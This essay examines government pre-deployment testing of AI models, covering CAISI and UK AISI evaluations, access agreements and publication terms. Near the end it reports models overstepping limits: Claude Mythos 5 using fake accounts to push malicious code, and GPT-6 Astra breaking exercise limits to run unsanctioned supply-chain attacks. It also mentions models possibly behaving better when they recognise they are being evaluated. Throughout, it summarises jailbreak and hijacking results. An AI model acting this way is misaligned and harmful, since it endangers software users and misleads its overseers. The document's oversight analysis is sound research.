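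The first argument against leaving bias out of government testing is that a biased model that helps to screen tenants or job applicants could harm many people long before anyone uses a model to build a weapon. Outside researchers can study some of this bias, but usually only after release, and they may never see the version that an employer or a government department uses. Public agencies also buy AI systems for their own work, so they need to know whether those systems treat people fairly, even if the national testing institute leaves that question to someone else.

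The American list of risks was also political at times. In September 2025, two months after the Action Plan, CAISI published an evaluation in which models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models tested. CAISI later used a larger set of questions to evaluate Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.

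The results were useful. A business that relies on a model for news summaries should know whether it repeats state propaganda, and testing in several languages exposed a difference that an English test would have missed. But the test measured misinformation only against the Chinese government's messages, and the same could be done for other governments, including the American one. CAISI could have answered this objection by asking the same models about false claims from several countries.

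The narrow scope is easiest to defend for pre-deployment tests, where time is short and the government has information that others lack. It is much harder to defend as a rule for everything a government does with AI. A sensible division would have the security testers cover weapons and cyberattacks, and give another public body the money and access to test for discrimination. If one institute stops testing for a harm and no other body takes over, the government saves little and the public knows less about that harm.

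### Testing Chinese models

The AI Action Plan also directed CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. In its first evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions hidden in their work as agents built on leading American models. When testers used a common method for getting round safeguards, that DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

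Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. His department was responsible for the test and for promoting American technology, so readers had reason to wonder whether it would have published a less flattering result.

CAISI's later work gives some reassurance. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro used nine benchmarks that CAISI had committed to before seeing the results (CAISI, 2026). Two of the test sets, including one that CAISI had built, were not public, so developers were less likely to have trained on them. CAISI also repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests to check that it was running the model properly.

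To combine the scores, CAISI used item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI found the values that best fit the results and converted the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times DeepSeek V4's.

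CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas DeepSeek's own figures put it level with models released about two months earlier. Much of the disagreement came from the choice of tests. On CAISI's software test with hidden tasks, DeepSeek scored 44% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60%, but DeepSeek beat Opus on all three mathematics benchmarks. CAISI gave five subject areas equal weight, and a different weighting would have produced a different lag. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it used hidden tests and committed to its benchmarks in advance, but "eight months" summarizes results on nine benchmarks and is not a general measure of Chinese AI.

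CAISI also published results that favoured Chinese developers, which it probably would have left out if it had wanted only propaganda. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) described that Chinese model as probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, and reported that none of the public hijacking attacks had succeeded against it. The report covered general ability, cyberattacks, hijacking and safeguards against cyber and biological misuse, but no longer included the test for party narratives.

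In July 2026 UK AISI joined CAISI to examine Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking, and the institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in a part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76%. Shen (2026) noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that those American models were unnamed. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the full 32-step attack once in ten attempts.

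The institutes tested the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, and the public cannot get those versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The results show that the American models were better at hacking, but not which model would give more help to an ordinary criminal. Kimi K3's weights were due for public release within days, so it could have been more useful to a criminal despite being the weaker model.

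Naming the Chinese model but not the American ones also points to a wider imbalance. Since CAISI took its present form, the model evaluations in its news feed have been about Chinese systems. The pre-deployment test listed there dates from the time of the US AI Safety Institute. Although the centre had reportedly stopped publishing its reports on AI models by August 2026, the feed has an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that came out on 14 August. Americans can therefore read much more about the weaknesses of foreign models that many of them do not use than about those of the models they use every day.

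The explanation is partly practical. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own computers without asking Z.ai, and it owed the company no confidentiality. CAISI needs American developers' cooperation to test their unreleased models, and they might withdraw it if CAISI published every weakness. National security may also justify keeping some results secret. None of this explains why a government could not publish a similar report on an American model that is already on sale.

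CAISI already has much of the material for a public report on an American model. Its GLM-5.2 assessment gives scores for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same benchmarks, including one in which both models built attacks on browser software. CAISI has also tested the public versions of several American models for hijacking and weak safeguards. The objection that American models are tested only in private is therefore overstated, but they appear in public mainly as the standard that Chinese models fail to reach. CAISI could correct much of this imbalance by giving an American model the same kind of report, with its failures in the headline.

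## Getting access to AI models

CAISI could test the Chinese model GLM-5.2 by downloading it. It cannot download unreleased OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models, which run only on computers that the developer owns or rents. The developer therefore decides which version the testers see, for how long and with how much help. Poor access can make a dangerous model look safe, so anyone judging a pre-deployment test needs to know what access the testers had.

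### What a tester needs

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how well the model could carry out AI research. METR (2026) lists what Anthropic provided. METR had ten business days of access through an API, a connection that lets software send questions to a model, and could read the model's reasoning, the text it writes while working out an answer. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. METR based its assessment mainly on Anthropic's information and ran only a few tests itself.

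Government testers need some time with both an early version of a model and the final one. Testing an early version gives the developer time to fix what the testers find. But developers may keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so the early results may not hold for the final version. The developer should also tell testers what changed between the two.

Testers also need a version with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable is on general sale and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos permits more of these tasks, and Anthropic gives only vetted users direct access to it. A full test needs both versions. A tester with only Fable might conclude that the model was poor at hacking when the safeguards were blocking the work, and testing only Mythos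 would measure the danger but not how well Fable's safeguards contain it.

The number of queries a tester may send matters because some failures are rare. If a model fails in a fraction p of independent attempts, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In Gray Swan's 2025 competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about 0.5% of the time. At that rate, a tester with 100 attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success, and would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance. Skilled attackers learn from their failures, so real attempts are not independent, but a tight limit on queries still makes a model look safer than it is. The developer also has to exempt testers from the automatic systems that suspend accounts for suspicious behaviour.

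A developer's internal records can help testers explain a model's behaviour. During a UK AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because Anthropic's training had improved or because the models had noticed that they were being evaluated. The test results fit both explanations, but records of how Anthropic trained the models and how they behaved in ordinary use could help to distinguish between them.

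Testers need time before release because later findings cannot keep a dangerous model off the market. METR had only ten business days. Executive Order 14409 allows at most 30 days, which is still less than the five weeks that California's red teams considered too short. Testers can also lose much of this time to setup. California's vendors delivered equipment late while the end date stayed fixed, so an agreement should start the testing period only once testers have a working system.

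Finally, testers need staff at the developer who will answer questions. A low score can mean that a model is weak or that the testers ran it badly. CAISI guarded against the second possibility with DeepSeek V4 by repeating one of DeepSeek's own tests, but an unreleased model may have no published scores to compare with. An engineer who knows the model can often spot testing mistakes quickly. The same engineer might also steer testers away from awkward areas, so testers should record the advice they receive.

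### What the agreements provide

The US government made its first agreements of this kind in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute. The memorandums provided for access to new models before and after public release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. A memorandum of understanding usually records what the parties intend to do and is much harder to enforce than an ordinary contract.

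In May 2026 the institute's successor, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had already renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directions and Trump's AI Action Plan, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memorandums (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The new terms probably emphasise national security, since the Action Plan and the Secretary both did, but the announcement did not list the changes.

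The table sets out what NIST made public about the agreements and what a tester or an outside reader would still want to know.

| Subject | What NIST announced | What the announcement left open |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Tests before and after release | How many days the testers get before release |
| Versions | Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards | Whether they must do so when asked |
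| Setting | The agreements support testing in classified environments | Which tests take place there |
| Testers | Evaluators from across government may take part | Whether a developer can object to any of them |
| Amount of work | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models | How many each developer's models received, and how long each took |
| Changes | The drafting is flexible, to keep up with advances in AI | Whether a developer can withdraw, and with how much notice |

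The word "frequently" is encouraging, but it also means that CAISI has sometimes worked without the versions it most needs. The total of 40 evaluations shows that the centre was busy, but it combines tests before and after release, and a two-day check of one skill could count as much as a month's work.

Classified settings matter because a weapons expert's questions can reveal secrets, so the model has to run where the developer's staff cannot read those questions. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from different agencies that gives regular feedback on the tests. Developers have a good reason to cooperate because they get advice they could not buy elsewhere.

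According to NIST, the aims of the agreements are to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements, and help the government understand AI capabilities and international competition. Microsoft said that under its agreement it would develop shared datasets and workflows with government scientists and probe models for "unexpected behaviors", as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Working together on the tests can make them better suited to the product, but the developer also learns what the testers will look for. A tester should keep some of its questions private, as CAISI did with one of its software tests for DeepSeek.

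Microsoft also signed a similar agreement with UK AISI, which had been testing leading companies' models before release since shortly after it was created in 2023. That testing was also voluntary.

Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that all five major American AI laboratories now took part in the US government's tests. That count leaves out Meta, which was not among the companies in NIST's announcement. Meta joined talks in August about the government's voluntary cyber tests, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026).

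### The joint tests of 2024

In late 2024, the American and British institutes used their early access to jointly test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They published their reports in November and December, after the models had gone on sale.

The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and the test of Sonnet also covered safeguards. On a public set of 40 hacking challenges, the American institute found that o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best other model it had tried. Sonnet solved 32.5%. Both institutes got past most of the Sonnet safeguards they tested with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions.

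The institutes called their findings preliminary and said they had limited time and resources. They compared each model with earlier ones and did not certify either as safe, which was sensible for a short test. Even if the testers missed something, it would still be true that o1 solved more challenges than its predecessors, but a claim that it could not carry out a serious attack might be false. These models are now far behind the best ones, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. But the tests showed that two governments could examine the same unreleased model without one waiting for the other.

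### How access changed in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration moved American testing towards security in 2025. It also used its AI Action Plan to tell regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems. Claims Journal (2026) pointed out that CAISI's tests could lead to new enforcement of existing laws. If so, a company that volunteers a model might help regulators build a case against it, which could make its lawyers more cautious about internal records.

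The government became much more interested in early access in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its first Mythos model was good at finding weak points in computer defences. The new agreements followed in May, when officials were considering a formal role for the government in vetting new models. Some wanted the government to see models first but not to have the power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

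The June executive order kept participation voluntary, but the administration was also using stronger methods. It imposed an export control order on Anthropic, which withdrew its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

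The government later also began approving the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, two programmes that give selected organisations early access to advanced models. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

"Voluntary" therefore describes the executive order accurately but is somewhat misleading about the companies' position. A developer that refuses to let CAISI test a model has to consider how the rest of the government might respond. This probably makes refusal less likely, and it weakens the idea that American testers depend entirely on a company's goodwill. But the pressure comes mostly from the White House. CAISI has gained no legal right to see a model, so its access now depends partly on political support it does not control.

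### Does voluntary access make testers cautious?

The worry about voluntary access is that a developer can shorten a test, delay it or refuse the next one. Testers who want access to the next model therefore have a reason not to offend its developer, a pressure much like the "structural capture" that Whittaker describes. They might choose a less embarrassing test or give the company the benefit of the doubt on a borderline result.

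The events of September 2026 support the first step, because UK AISI lost early access to an important new model and could do little about it. They provide less evidence for the second, because the reported cause was a request from the American government, and no report suggested that Anthropic was punishing the institute for an unfavourable finding.

There is some evidence against the second step. UK AISI's finding about Mythos 5's fake accounts was unflattering to Anthropic, and the institute publicly disputed the company's more favourable account of its newer models. An institute afraid to offend could have accepted that better training was the reason. British ministers did not seem timid either. On 12 October, just after reports that the institute had regained its access, the AI minister was due to say in a speech that the leading companies could not be left to regulate themselves.

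This is only one institute. Anthropic had agreed that Mythos 5 behaved badly, so publishing the main finding was easier for the institute than publishing a contested one would have been. UK AISI is also unusually well funded and well known, so a company would find it awkward to stop working with it. A smaller institute might behave differently.

Defenders of voluntary access reply that companies give testers deeper access when they cooperate willingly than they would under legal compulsion. A law can require a company to hand over specific items, but outsiders often do not know what to ask for, and a friendly engineer may mention an odd result they would not have thought to request. A company under legal orders has reason to interpret each request narrowly, route every answer through its lawyers and treat the testers as opponents. Laws also change slowly, while the useful forms of access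 change with each generation of models.

The American experience offers some support for this. Developers have given CAISI models without safeguards under voluntary agreements, and METR interviewed Anthropic's staff, a kind of help that is difficult to compel. But neither case shows that the companies would have given less if a law had required them to take part, and by 2026 the American companies were cooperating with a government that had shown it could restrict their products.

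California's 2007 review supports the other side. Three vendors, under legal compulsion, gave Bowen's testers working machines and complete source code, which is much more than an AI company provides through an API alone. The vendors delivered late, as the defenders would expect of companies under compulsion, but the testers still received enough to break into all three systems.

Compulsion and cooperation can also be combined. A law could set a minimum level of access, such as a number of days and a version with reduced safeguards, and leave anything more to agreement. One template is Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose AI model, including its source code, when the Commission needs to evaluate it. A company would still have reasons to offer more than the minimum, including the security advice it receives in return.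 The tester would have less to lose by publishing a harsh finding, because the company could withdraw only the access beyond the minimum.

Where no law requires developers to provide access, a sponsor can still discourage refusals. It could publish, for every major model, when it asked for access, which version it received and for how many days. This information would reveal nothing about the model's weaknesses. At present, the public may learn that a developer skipped a test only when a journalist finds out.

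The American companies have meanwhile agreed to another route. Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on AI on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and accepted deadlines for internal safety teams and controls. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Auditors paid by a company may well see more of its internal records than a government institute does. But each company will hire its own, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat, so these audits would be a poor replacement for government tests.

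### Which government tests first

Voluntary access also lets a developer give a model to one government's testers and withhold it from another's. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. Eight days later Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had not given the model to UK AISI, although similar American organisations had received it. It was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

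Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge offered an explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), Politico relied on a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, so it is fairly solid even though the main sources were anonymous.

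The companies and the White House said little in the replies collected in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. In its launch announcement, Anthropic had said only that it was coordinating with the American government to bring in more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

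The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The institute had never before missed an Anthropic model, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. The official may have meant only that American testers should go first, which would still have allowed the British to test before release.

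The timing was also odd. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) interprets the request as covering these models. Once a model is on general sale, British testers can normally use it like any other customer, so withholding it mainly denies them the versions with reduced safeguards. By then, it is also too late for them to warn the developer before release.

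There is a reasonable case for giving American testers access first. A model that can find unknown flaws in common software is dangerous until someone fixes those flaws, and each additional organisation with access adds some risk of a leak. The case is strongest for a model like Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards. If the American testers needed only a few days to check the most important systems, the British would lose little by waiting.

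But British hospitals, banks and ministries use much of the same software as American ones and face many of the same attackers, so they also benefit from early warning. Testing one after the other takes longer than testing together. If the Americans used all 30 days that the executive order allows, the developer would have to delay the release or leave the British out. A second team with its own tests can also catch what the first one missed. This mattered more than usual in September, when the American centre was no longer publishing its reports.

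The White House reversed the request within weeks, according to a *Telegraph* report of 11 October, so American developers could again give UK AISI models before release. A Reuters report in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and says the change also covered Google DeepMind.

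The reversal restored UK AISI's access but gave it no right to keep that access. Having its own budget and staff does not protect the institute against a decision in Washington. Britain could pass a law requiring early access to any model sold there, but if the American government then forbade a developer to share a model, the company would have to break one country's rules or stay out of the British market. An agreement between the two governments would be more useful. It could let both institutes start testing on the same day, as they could in 2024, and set a short maximum delay for models that pose an urgent threat to American systems.

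## Agreeing beforehand who may publish

The agreement that gives testers access to a system usually also settles what they may tell others about it. The best time to negotiate these terms is before the test, when neither the sponsor nor the system owner knows whether the findings will be embarrassing. The table lists six common terms, starting with the least restrictive. The time periods are only suggestions.

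| Term | Good reason for it | How people abuse it | Clause that limits the abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication right | Nobody can bury a finding | A tester seeks attention by publishing a working attack before the owner can repair the flaw | The tester sends the owner its findings 30 days ahead and leaves out instructions for repeating an attack |
| Fixed embargo | The owner gets time for repairs | The owner asks for one extension after another | The embargo ends on a calendar date, with one extension at most, for reasons the tester may publish |
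| Review for secrets only | Passwords, trade secrets and intelligence stay private | The reviewer calls embarrassing facts secret | The contract lists what counts as secret; the reviewer explains each cut within 20 working days, and an outsider settles disputes |
| Owner's consent | An owner who could refuse the test may accept it on this condition | The owner refuses, or bargains for softer wording | Silence for 30 days counts as consent; after a refusal, the tester may announce that the owner refused |
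| Sponsor's consent | Officials may need to warn other agencies first | Officials wait until an election or announcement has passed | The legislature's auditor gets the report on the same day as the sponsor, which may add comments but not change the text |
| Classification | The report would reveal intelligence sources or help someone build a weapon | Officials classify a whole report to hide a few awkward pages | Officials classify passage by passage and publish a summary by a set date |

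Someone with a right of consent can block a whole report without giving a reason, while a reviewer who may remove only secrets has to identify a particular sentence and explain why it should be removed. The two rights can look similar in a contract. The Pentagon's disclosure policy is an extreme case of consent, because the department is both sponsor and owner and can withhold its consent indefinitely.

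A sponsor can combine several terms, as California did in 2007 when it kept the instructions for attacks in confidential reports and published the rest. The sponsor of a pre-deployment test of an AI model might classify a few passages about weapons and embargo everything else until the model's release. The embargo needs a final date, because a developer that cancelled the release but kept using the model internally could otherwise keep the testers silent indefinitely.

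None of these restrictions has to cover whether the test took place, who paid for it, which version the testers attacked or whether anyone blocked publication. These facts rarely help an attacker, and they give outsiders enough information to request the rest.

### When governments pay for research

There is little systematic evidence on how often sponsors suppress security findings. Public health offers a rough comparison. *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers who had tested programmes on diet, exercise, sexual health, smoking, alcohol or drugs. The team identified 208 trials and received replies about 104 of them. They asked each researcher about seven kinds of interference in a single trial, such as a funder asking for changes to the conclusions or delaying the results until after an election.

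Of the 98 authors who answered these questions, 18 (18%) reported at least one kind of interference. The most common, reported by 9%, was a funder's reluctance to publish results it considered unfavourable. Among authors with money from ministries, councils and similar bodies, 28% (nine authors) reported interference, compared with 19% (five authors) of those funded by government agencies that exist only to support research. This difference could easily be chance. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of interference were 2.2 times as high for the ministries and councils, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 12. A real difference would be unsurprising, because a ministry that runs a programme has more to lose from a bad result. No author with only industry or charitable funding reported interference, but the sample was too small to show that private funders behave better.

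The overall rate of 18% is also uncertain. It would be 9% if none of the authors who did not reply had experienced interference, and 59% if all of them had. McCrabb and colleagues think 18% is too low, because they found authors through published papers and so missed any trial that a funder had suppressed completely. But they also counted authors who reported only "a little" interference, and they did not ask whether a reluctant funder had actually stopped anything. The survey is therefore better evidence of pressure than of suppression. Many Australian funding agreements require approval before publication, and the researchers recommend that governments drop such clauses.

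In Britain, the charity Sense about Science asked Stephen Sedley, a former Court of Appeal judge, to investigate delays to research that the government had commissioned from outsiders. Sedley could not calculate how often delays occurred, because many departments did not know what they had commissioned (*Missing Evidence*, 2016). Only four of 24 gave him a full list of studies, and ten said that finding the information would cost too much. He relied on nine cases, most of which had become public through the media.

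Sedley found no recent evidence of indefinite suppression but good evidence of delay. Researchers who studied food banks said the environment department had held back their findings for eight months. The department blamed peer review, although the researchers said the first review had been positive. The findings contradicted a minister who had rejected any link between benefit reforms and the growing use of food banks.

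In another case, the researchers had agreed to a term that let ministers control when their findings were published. A team at the University of Sheffield estimated that a minimum price for alcohol would prevent about 625 deaths a year after ten years, compared with about 15 for a ban on selling alcohol below cost. Their report came out on the day that ministers rejected the minimum price and chose the ban, too late to inform the debate. The researchers said that the government had not barred them from publishing. They had agreed at the start to wait for its response to a public consultation.

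Sedley recommended that research contracts include a clear commitment to prompt publication and settle the review process and its timing in advance. If officials doubt the quality of a study, they can publish their objections with it. The economist Jonathan Portes warned him that stricter rules would give ministers more reason not to commission independent research at all. Sedley replied that departments with research registers were among those that did the most research, but this is weak evidence, because a department with many studies has more need of a register. Portes's warning probably applies even more to security tests, where a sponsor may fear that publication will help attackers as well as embarrass officials. A fixed embargo addresses the risk from attackers without letting the sponsor withhold findings because they are embarrassing.

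Rutter's *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy* concluded that Sedley had mostly found disorganisation. If so, publication dates and a central register would solve much of the problem without anyone having to prove bad faith. The government was less interested in a register. A minister told the House of Lords that departments could already publish their research in a single place (Hansard, 2017), but that does not help a department that has lost track of its own studies.

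### Georgia's sealed report

A court can also set the terms of publication, as happened when a group of Georgia voters sued the state over its election equipment. The plaintiffs commissioned Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and Drew Springall, of Auburn University, to examine Dominion's ImageCast X, a ballot-marking device that prints a ballot from the choices voters make on a screen. In a post for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, Halderman wrote that he and Springall had received a device and a ballot scanner set up as for a real Georgia election. He filed the report under seal on 1 July 2021.

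The judge, Amy Totenberg, feared that someone could use the findings to hack Georgia's system during an election, according to the Atlanta newspaper AJC. CISA then reviewed the system and, on 3 June 2022, published a national advisory that confirmed the flaws and recommended protective measures. CISA had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in an election.

Through its lawyers, Dominion hired MITRE, a nonprofit that does much of its work for the federal government, to review Halderman's claims. MITRE's *Independent Technical Review* (2022) judged the attacks impractical, given officials' controls on access to the equipment. Halderman and other computer scientists objected that MITRE had not tested a device itself and had assumed that those controls worked, although outsiders had copied voting software in Coffee County, Georgia, in January 2021.

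The two sides were repeating California's argument about procedures. In a statement carried by AllOnGeorgia, Dominion's chief executive complained that Halderman's review had ignored safeguards such as access controls and audits. The criticism was fair, but events in Coffee County gave reason to doubt the access controls on which MITRE's conclusion depended.

It helped to settle part of this dispute that the finder, the verifier and the owner were separate. Halderman worked for one side of a lawsuit and MITRE for the manufacturer, so a sceptical reader could doubt either. CISA worked for neither, and after its advisory Georgia could not plausibly dismiss the flaws as a hired expert's invention. The two sides still argued about how likely an attack was, because the advisory did not settle that.

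The seal lasted almost two years, during which Georgia's officials could reject findings that voters could not read. For the first 11 months, no advisory confirmed that the flaws existed. A group of computer security experts argued in *Unsealing the Halderman report would be Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure* (Freedom to Tinker, 2023) that secrecy harms users once a vendor has had reasonable time to fix a flaw.

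The seal also affected the two sides unequally. Law360 (2022) reported that the plaintiffs had accused Dominion of breaking a court order by giving MITRE an unredacted copy to obtain a rebuttal. Whether or not this broke the order, Dominion had an outside review of a report that most independent experts could not see.

Eventually the plaintiffs, Georgia's Secretary of State, Dominion and CISA all asked for the report's release. Totenberg unsealed both documents in June 2023, with redactions in Halderman's. Starks (2023) noted in *Court unseals long-awaited election security reports* that the two sides still disagreed about what to conclude. In *Raffensperger Update to MITRE Report* (2023), Georgia's Secretary of State said MITRE's review proved that "voting machines do not flip votes". The review could not prove that, because it assessed one expert's claims about possible attacks. Nor did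 Halderman's report show that anyone had ever altered a vote.

A government that commissions a similar test could avoid much of this. It could give the full report immediately to the manufacturer, CISA and election officials in every state that uses the device, and set a date for publishing a redacted version. The usual 90 days before disclosing software flaws might be too short, because a repaired voting machine may need new certification. If the manufacturer then wanted a second opinion, the original tester could publish a reply alongside it.

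### UK AISI's reports on AI models

UK AISI set out its first rules in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* in February 2024, a few months after its launch. It promised to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It would keep details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate a test. That November, Ilott and Leung reported in *Our First Year* that the institute had evaluated 16 models and could not release all the results because they often contained sensitive material. These are good reasons to withhold some results, but readers cannot tell whether a missing result was dangerous, unimportant or merely awkward for a developer.

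UK AISI's first detailed results, published in May 2024, covered five models under the code names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The institute found that all the models whose safeguards it tested were highly vulnerable to simple attacks. Green also complied with up to 28% of one set of harmful questions without any attack. The institute gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model. The public learned that safeguards were generally weak but could not tell which model was worst, although all five were already in public use. Anonymity may have made the companies more willing to cooperate with a new institute, but it removed most of the commercial pressure to improve.

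The institute soon began naming models, and by November 2024 it had named Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its joint report with the Americans. The AISI blog has since carried reports on named models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot, and the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* on 1 December 2026. Its unpublished results can still be useful. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), findings also inform the institute's dealings with AI companies, national security bodies and foreign partners.

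AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes a useful protection against selective reporting. Before the institute's staff get access to a model, they write and approve a draft report setting out the methods and the kinds of headline claims they expect to make. This makes it harder to quietly drop a measure after seeing an awkward score, though outsiders could check for this only if the institute published the draft.

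The institute's rules on developers' comments were less clear. It said it needed time to report results to companies before release and was still working out with them how much information to share. It set no public deadline for their comments and did not list what they could ask it to remove. A short published rule would help. For example, it might give developers ten working days to correct factual mistakes and identify trade secrets, and have the institute record every change they requested.

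AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) shows why a tester needs its own right to publish. Before the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested the model on difficult hacking exercises to see whether it would go beyond them and carry out a supply-chain attack, which means putting malicious code into software that other people use. According to the report, the tests were entirely simulated, and AISI had switched off the filters designed to block such activity.

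Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra carried out these attacks in 29.2% of the simulations. It took unsanctioned actions more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The technical report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), adds that the model often reasoned about the limits of the exercise and then broke them. The model may have done some of this because it recognised that it was in a simulation, but the institute still considered the behaviour concerning.

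OpenAI had given a more reassuring summary at the launch on 3 September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both sets of results can be right, because ordinary coding gives a model less reason to attack outsiders than a hacking puzzle it cannot solve. But someone who read only OpenAI's summary would have had little idea that Astra did worse than Sol in the institute's tests.

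The security company Socket made the finding public on 4 September in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. But the institute's own report came out on 28 September, 25 days after the launch, when many customers had already decided whether to use the model. A right to publish on the day of release would have let them read the tester's account alongside the developer's. It is encouraging, though, that the institute published despite a threat to its access. Four days earlier, Politico had reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute.

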